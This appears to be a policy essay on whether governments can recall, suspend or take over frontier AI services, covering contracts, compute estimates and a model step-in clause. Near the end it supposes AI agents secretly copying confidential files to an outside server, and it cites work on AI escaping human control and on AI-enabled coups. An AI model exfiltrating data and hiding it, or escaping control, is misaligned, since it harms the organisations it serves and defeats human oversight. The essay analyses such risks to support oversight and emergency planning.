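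The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. This resembles what happened between Lutnick and Anthropic, except that the provider has procedural rights and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

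The criteria are too imprecise for a developer to say in advance exactly what would cause a recall. The Commission must have a serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU before it demands measures to reduce that risk, but Article 93 requires only that a request for a recall be "necessary and appropriate". The developer would still know who decides, what the decision must rest on and where to appeal.

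A recall works best on a hosted service, which the provider can switch off. For a government-side deployment, the provider can only ask its customer to stop. For an open-weight model, the provider can take down the official download but cannot retrieve the copies people already have. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

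Three main proposals from members of Congress would give the US government a similar power on a clearer basis than export law. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They would leave stricter state laws in place.

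| Proposal | Status | Main terms on control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised proposal, not law | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal, not law | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for unintended harm to third parties |

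The MONITOR Act would change the timing most. A regulator that rejects a model before release doesn't take anything away from customers, whereas the June order removed a service they were already using. Approval before release would not catch a fault that appeared later, so the power to block a model would still matter. The approval process would also delay useful models, and the regulator would need enough skilled staff to keep the delay short.

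The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on the company's permission, unlike METR's team at Anthropic. They would also give the government its own evidence before it acted, which it had little of in June. But most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, the government would have had to rely on contracts and export controls until mid-2028.

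Transformer's comparison describes powers to delay, restrict or block a model, but none that would let the government keep a model running after its developer had withdrawn it.

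## Whether a government could take over a frontier AI service

A government that wanted to keep a frontier model running without its developer would have to take over enough of the developer's work to keep it going until it found a replacement. The difficulty depends mostly on where the model runs. If a copy runs on the government's own machines, officials mainly need permission to keep using it and people to maintain it, but if the developer hosts the service, they need almost everything required to run it.

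### What a takeover needs

To take over a frontier AI service, the government needs the model's weights and a licence to use them. The weights are files, so they are easier to move than a prison or a steelworks, but officials who hold them without a licence would have to rely on a statute or expect a lawsuit.

It also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto chips, divides the work among them and handles users' requests. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so outside engineers had to do roughly what a government would do after a takeover. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that two open-source programs ran the model on Nvidia's chips from the first day. On a leading AMD chip, the model at first produced only one or two tokens (short pieces of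 text) a second for each user, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers took 26 days to make it more than a hundred times faster.

Nvidia's own serving program had a more worrying fault, because it ran V4 Pro without crashing but produced invalid text. Nvidia's engineers had written part of the program for smaller models, and a built-in check stopped it from running V4 Pro. They removed the check without adding support for the larger model, and more than a week passed before anyone found the cause of the invalid text. A benefits agency in the same position might have sent out bad decisions while its monitoring screens showed a healthy system.

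A government taking over a closed model could avoid much of this if it received the developer's serving software and used the same chips. If it received only the weights, its engineers would have to write software for a design they had never seen.

Staff are harder to replace. Shan and colleagues estimate that engineers spent thousands of hours tuning V4 Pro, and they were specialists with access to one another's code. The Ministry of Justice could borrow experienced officers for HMP Birmingham from 104 public prisons, but no government runs frontier AI services from which it could borrow engineers. A hosted provider's staff would not transfer to the government either.

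The new operator would also have to match the developer's security for the weights and watch for misuse. The US District Court for the Northern District of California lists three protections for the commercial version of Claude: its training, the safeguards around it and the usage policy. Only the training is part of the weights. The government would have to obtain the safeguards separately, and after a takeover it would be policing its own compliance with the policy. It would also need someone to read the risk scores that Claude Gov records, since Anthropic cannot see them.

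A government that took over a frontier AI service would have a working copy of the model as it was on the day of the takeover, but it could not realistically produce new versions. Training a successor requires the developer's research team, its data and far more computing power than running the existing model.

### Three places a model can run

The table compares three arrangements already in use.

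| | Hosted by the provider | Partner's government cloud | Government machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's Pentagon service | Claude Gov on partners' platforms | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos |
| Who runs the computers | Provider or its cloud company | Contractor or cloud company | Contractor-run government laboratory |
| Where the weights are | With the provider | In the partner's systems | On a government computer, on unpublished terms |
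| Who watches for misuse | Provider, with its own filters and security-cleared staff | Partner and government | Unpublished |
| If the provider withdraws | Service stops | Copy can keep running if the partner co-operates | Copy can keep running |
| What a takeover would still need | Weights, software, computers, staff, safeguards and a licence | A licence, and the partner's machines and staff | A licence and technical support |
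| New versions | From the provider only | From the provider only | From the provider only |

The Los Alamos deployment is the existing arrangement closest to a state-run frontier model. Under the January 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to work with Microsoft, and the laboratory would share its Venado supercomputer with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In August 2025, NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, announced that it had moved Venado to a classified network and that OpenAI's models were running on it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3.

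The deployment shows that a leading developer will put a closed model on a government computer, even a classified one. The announcements do not disclose whether the laboratory may copy the weights, whether OpenAI can demand them back, or what happens when the agreement ends. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for NNSA, so the people operating the computer are not civil servants.

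The copy was also out of date. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 and its successor, GPT-5, on 7 August, three weeks before the announcement. Moving a model onto a classified network takes time, so a government that insists on running its own copy will often be using an outdated model, even when it has good relations with the developer.

### Who has a contract with whom

Few governments buy a frontier model straight from its developer and run it themselves. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, as Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains, and Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon was separate. Palantir and Anthropic had announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on Amazon's cloud. Their contracts are not public, but an arrangement with a prime contractor and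 a cloud company would typically involve four:

- **Government and prime contractor:** the contractor supplies a platform that includes the model.
- **Prime contractor and developer:** the developer licenses the model, subject to its usage policy.
- **Prime contractor and cloud company:** the cloud company supplies the computers.
- **Developer and cloud company:** the developer sets the terms on which the cloud company may store and run the weights.

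The government is a party only to the first contract. If it stepped in under that contract, it could take over the prime contractor's work, but it would get only the rights the contractor had, and the licence's restrictions would still apply. If the contractor owed the cloud company $3 million when it failed, the cloud company might shut down the machines unless someone paid. The developer could also have a right to end the licence if its customer changed.

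A separate agreement between the government and the developer might not fix this. Tillipman warns that when a model reaches users through a contractor's platform, the contractor's commercial agreement with the developer may govern its use instead. The government would need direct agreements with the developer and the cloud company, like those that PFI authorities sign with subcontractors. These would have to require both companies to keep working if the government takes the prime contractor's place, and state what the government must pay and who can act first.

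The type of contract also affects whether a developer must keep working during a dispute. Under ordinary US procurement rules, a contractor that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. The "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon signed with AI developers fall outside the law on contract disputes, so a developer has this duty only if the parties wrote it in. If a prime contractor supplies the developer's model under an ordinary contract, the duty falls on the prime contractor, which could not perform it without the model.

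### Illustrative calculation: how long a frozen copy keeps its lead

Suppose the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by L months. If a government takes over the best model available and receives no new versions, its copy will stay ahead of free open-weight models for about L months. If the copy was already A months old at the takeover, the lead will last only about L minus A months.

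Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, found as of 29 May that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag, of six to seven months, on cybersecurity tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

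The wait also depends heavily on the choice of substitute. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, so a defence ministry that refused to use Chinese models would wait nearly twice as long for a substitute.

| Substitute | Lag | A lead that began on 1 January would end |
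|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Early April |
| Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months | Early May |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Late June |
| Best open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | July |

These dates are rough because the lag varies from model to model. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, still scored slightly below o3 on Epoch's index more than seven months after o3's release, though the difference was well within the margin of error. A general index may also be a poor guide to how well a model would do one agency's work, and the dates depend on companies continuing to publish strong models.

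The frozen copy would still work after its lead ended, sorting benefits claims in May exactly as it did in January. But a takeover would be worth much less by then, since the government could get the same ability without the legal fight. If officials needed three months to obtain the weights and get them running, they would have perhaps one month of advantage left. They might do better to spend those months testing an open-weight replacement, ideally before any emergency began.

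### Illustrative calculation: how many computers

If a government had 100,000 staff and each used 50,000 tokens a day, including the documents they give the model and the answers it writes, they would use 5 billion tokens a day, or an average of about 58,000 a second.

A server with eight specialised chips can produce roughly 15,000 tokens a second when running a model the size of the one DeepSeek offered in 2025. DeepSeek disclosed 14,800, according to The Decoder. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's average as 1,850 per chip, which comes to the same total. Later that year vLLM, an open-source project, reported 2,200 per chip on Nvidia's newer H200s, or 17,600 for a server of eight.

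At 15,000 tokens a second, the staff would need four servers on average. Most staff work at the same time of day, so the government should plan for perhaps five times the average load, or twenty servers. Agents use far more text than people because they work through long tasks on their own. If agents raised total use a hundredfold, the average load alone would require about 400 servers.

These figures are for a skilled team. SGLang's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how outside engineers, using open software on twelve servers, nearly matched DeepSeek's speed. Their methods produced up to five times as much text as a standard set-up on the same machines. A government team that managed only the standard set-up might therefore get 3,000 tokens a second from each server.

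| Use | Tokens a second | Servers, expert team | Servers, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff, average | 58,000 | 4 | 20 |
| Office staff, five times the average | 289,000 | 20 | 97 |
| Agents, average | 5.8 million | 386 | about 1,930 |

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. At that price, twenty servers would cost about $2.8 million a year and 386 would cost about $54 million, not counting staff, security and spare machines. A large ministry could easily afford the twenty servers. The 386 servers would be more than the 227 or so that DeepSeek used on average to serve all its customers, and they would hold more chips than Venado's 2,560.

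The estimate may be too high for office staff, because much of their use would involve processing input text, which a server can do about five times as fast as it can generate text. It may be too low for a frontier model, since the leading developers do not publish the size of their models. A model that needed three times as much computing per token would triple every figure. The fast methods also work best across a group of servers, so four machines alone would probably run slower than the quoted speed.

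Even allowing generously for these errors, computers would not be the main obstacle to taking over an ordinary office service. A government could rent enough of them in advance and use them for other work until a takeover. A service built on agents would require a data centre, and the government might have to take that capacity from the cloud company already running the model.

### Applying a takeover to the four emergencies

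A takeover would be most feasible if the developer became insolvent. Its engineers would probably be willing to keep working if someone paid them, and the model would still be usable. As with Carillion, the quickest remedy would be to fund the existing operation while the courts looked for a buyer. The government could pay the cloud company directly, much as PFI authorities sometimes pay subcontractors. US bankruptcy law also lets a customer with a licence for intellectual property keep its existing rights if it keeps paying, even if the failed company's trustee rejects the contract. The trustee does not have to provide support or new versions. An agency with an installed copy might therefore be able to keep using it, but one that only had access to a hosted service would have no copy to keep.

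When an AI service performs badly, the right response depends on which supplier is at fault. If a prime contractor's platform keeps crashing but the model works well elsewhere, the government could step in and hire another firm to run the platform, provided the developer and the cloud company agreed to work with that firm. If the model itself gives poor answers, a new operator would get the same ones. The useful remedies would then be a right to return to the previous version if an update caused the problem, and a tested alternative from another developer.

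Refusal is harder, because the two sides may want different things from the clause. A developer might decide to stop serving a government altogether, or it might object only to a new use. If it stops altogether, an agreed transition period would give the government time to switch providers and make it less likely to use other powers. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. If the developer objects only to a new use, as in the Pentagon's dispute, a right to run the model would not give the government the use it wants.

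When a model is dangerous, the government needs to stop it, and taking over the service could make matters worse. Suppose an agency discovers that its AI agents have been copying confidential files to an outside server and hiding it. If the agency replaced the developer's engineers with its own, people who knew less about the system would run it, perhaps with fewer safeguards. The agency should cut off the agents' access to files and networks, preserve the evidence, and move urgent work to staff or another system. It would still need the developer's engineers to find the cause, unless it suspected they were involved.

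Proposals for AI emergency planning concentrate on this kind of danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines how well the US government could respond if an AI system escaped human control, a foreign power stole a model's weights, or users bypassed a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In all three scenarios, the government has to detect and contain the danger, not keep a public service running, so a clause written only for continuity would be of little use.

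### The case for a takeover clause

The main reason for such a clause is that governments increasingly depend on these models for work they have a duty to do. A ministry whose claims system stops cannot tell claimants to wait until the courts settle a contract dispute. If the model runs on government machines, a right to keep using it for a few months would place little burden on the developer and could prevent a serious interruption.

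A step-in clause could also restrain the government. In February 2026 the government gave Anthropic three days to answer an ultimatum backed by two statutes that Congress had not written for that purpose. If the contract had set out what counted as an emergency, what the government could take over and when it had to hand back control, officials would have had a less drastic option. The clause would not have stopped them from using the statutes, but a court might have asked why they had ignored a milder remedy that both sides had agreed to.

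Some writers expect much closer state control. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually lead a national project to build the most advanced AI. Cheng and Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), thought the government would more likely gain control gradually through a range of policies, without taking full ownership of the companies. A narrow takeover clause could be an alternative to either outcome, because it addresses a government's dependence on a service without giving it control of the company. It could also become a step towards them if officials kept extending the emergency, which is a good reason to put a firm end date in the clause.

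### Objections and replies

**Thieves could steal the weights during a transfer.** As with escrow, every new copy gives thieves another target. The government can avoid most of this risk by not moving the weights. It could put an approved operator in charge of the machines where the model already runs, or keep using a copy that it or its contractor already holds. If the developer hosted the model in its own data centre and refused to let anyone in, the government would need a copy prepared in advance or would have to do without the model.

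**The government would lose the provider's safeguards.** A developer that serves millions of customers may notice a new attack on its model long before a single agency does. The contract could require the developer to hand over its filters with the model and keep sending warnings about new attacks during the takeover. The government could also limit the model to a short list of tasks and known staff, which removes many of the dangers of a public service. That is a reasonable approach for a model that summarises case files, but a poor one for a model that searches for flaws in software, because a trusted employee could do great harm with it.

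**The government could abuse the power.** A public body might declare an emergency to remove limits it disliked, or use the model against its political opponents. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders who control advanced AI may no longer need the co-operation of soldiers and officials, whose refusal has sometimes stopped an illegal seizure of power. A clause could keep the usage policy in force during a takeover, require records that officials cannot alter, and let an independent body end the takeover. These protections depend on courts and inspectors who are willing to overrule the government. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon suggests that judges might hesitate to do so when officials cite national security. Where courts have lost their independence, even a carefully drafted clause would be dangerous.

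**Suppliers would decline to bid.** A developer is unlikely to risk weights worth billions of dollars for a $20 million contract. The government could limit its request to a licence to keep using an installed copy, within the limits the developer has already accepted. It could also pay for the right separately, so that bidders could price it. Jessica Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives companies a strong reason to accept whatever terms the government demands. This pressure might lead companies to sign a takeover clause, but a company that signed out of fear would have little incentive to make the takeover work.

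**Several governments could claim the same provider.** If a developer failed, the American, British and German governments could each run a copy of its model, but their contracts might entitle all three to help from the same 30 engineers. The contracts could set an order of priority, as PFI agreements do for lenders and authorities, or the governments could agree to fund one team together. In practice the developer's home government would probably come first, because it can give orders to the staff and restrict exports of the model. A foreign government should therefore count only on the copies, computers and people within its own territory.

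Together, the objections are persuasive against a general right to seize a hosted frontier model. They are much weaker against a limited right to keep an existing deployment running, and they hardly apply to a right to stop one. Contracts should therefore separate the government's power to suspend a model from its power to run it, and set a lower threshold for suspension.

### A clause in outline

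The following outline is for a government-side deployment that supports an essential service. It would need to be adapted to national law, and its time periods are suggestions. "Partial" means that a similar term exists, but no published contract applies it to a frontier model in this way.

| Part | Outline term | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Essential tasks | The parties list the tasks that must continue and the staff who may use the model for them. | Yes: the US defence clause on essential contractor services |
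| 2. Stopping | The authority may suspend the model at any time, and the supplier must provide a working means of doing so. | Yes: GSA's AI clause and the EU model clauses |
| 3. Grounds for running the model | The authority may take over if the supplier becomes insolvent, stops a listed task, or creates a serious risk that a takeover would reduce. A refusal to permit a new use is not a ground. | Partial: British step-in clauses cover most of the grounds, but not the exclusion |
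| 4. Notice | The authority states the ground, the tasks affected and the expected length, in advance where possible. | Yes: the PFI clause and the Model Services Contract |
| 5. Direct agreements | The developer and the cloud company agree to deal with the authority if the prime contractor fails, and the authority agrees to pay them from that date. | Partial: PFI direct agreements |
| 6. Continued support | The developer supports the listed tasks for six months at an agreed price, even during a dispute. | Partial: exit help in the Model Services Contract |
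| 7. Licence for the installed copy | The authority may run the installed version for up to 12 months after the supplier fails or withdraws. | None published for a frontier model |
| 8. Place and security | The weights stay where they are, and only an operator approved in advance may manage them. | Partial: contractor-run laboratories and the Los Alamos deployment |
| 9. Safeguards and limits | The usage policy and safeguards stay in force, and the operator keeps records that an independent inspector can read. | None published for a takeover |
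| 10. Payment | The authority pays the usual charges and the supplier's reasonable extra costs, less its own costs if the supplier was at fault. | Yes: the PFI clause |
| 11. Time limit and review | A takeover ends after 90 days unless an independent body renews it, and the supplier may ask that body to end it sooner. | Partial: US stop-work orders last 90 days, but the British step-in clauses set no limit |
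| 12. Hand-back | The supplier submits a plan to resume the service. If it does not resume, the authority deletes the weights when its licence ends. | Partial: step-out plans exist, but no published clause covers deletion of a frontier model |
| 13. Other governments | The supplier discloses any similar rights it has granted and the order in which it will honour them. | Partial: priority between lenders and authorities in PFI |
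| 14. Practice | Once a year the approved operator runs the listed tasks for a day without the developer's help. | Partial: yearly continuity tests and defence drills |

The authority would probably learn more from the yearly practice run than from any other part of the clause. If the operator could not restart the model, the authority would find out while the developer was still available to help.
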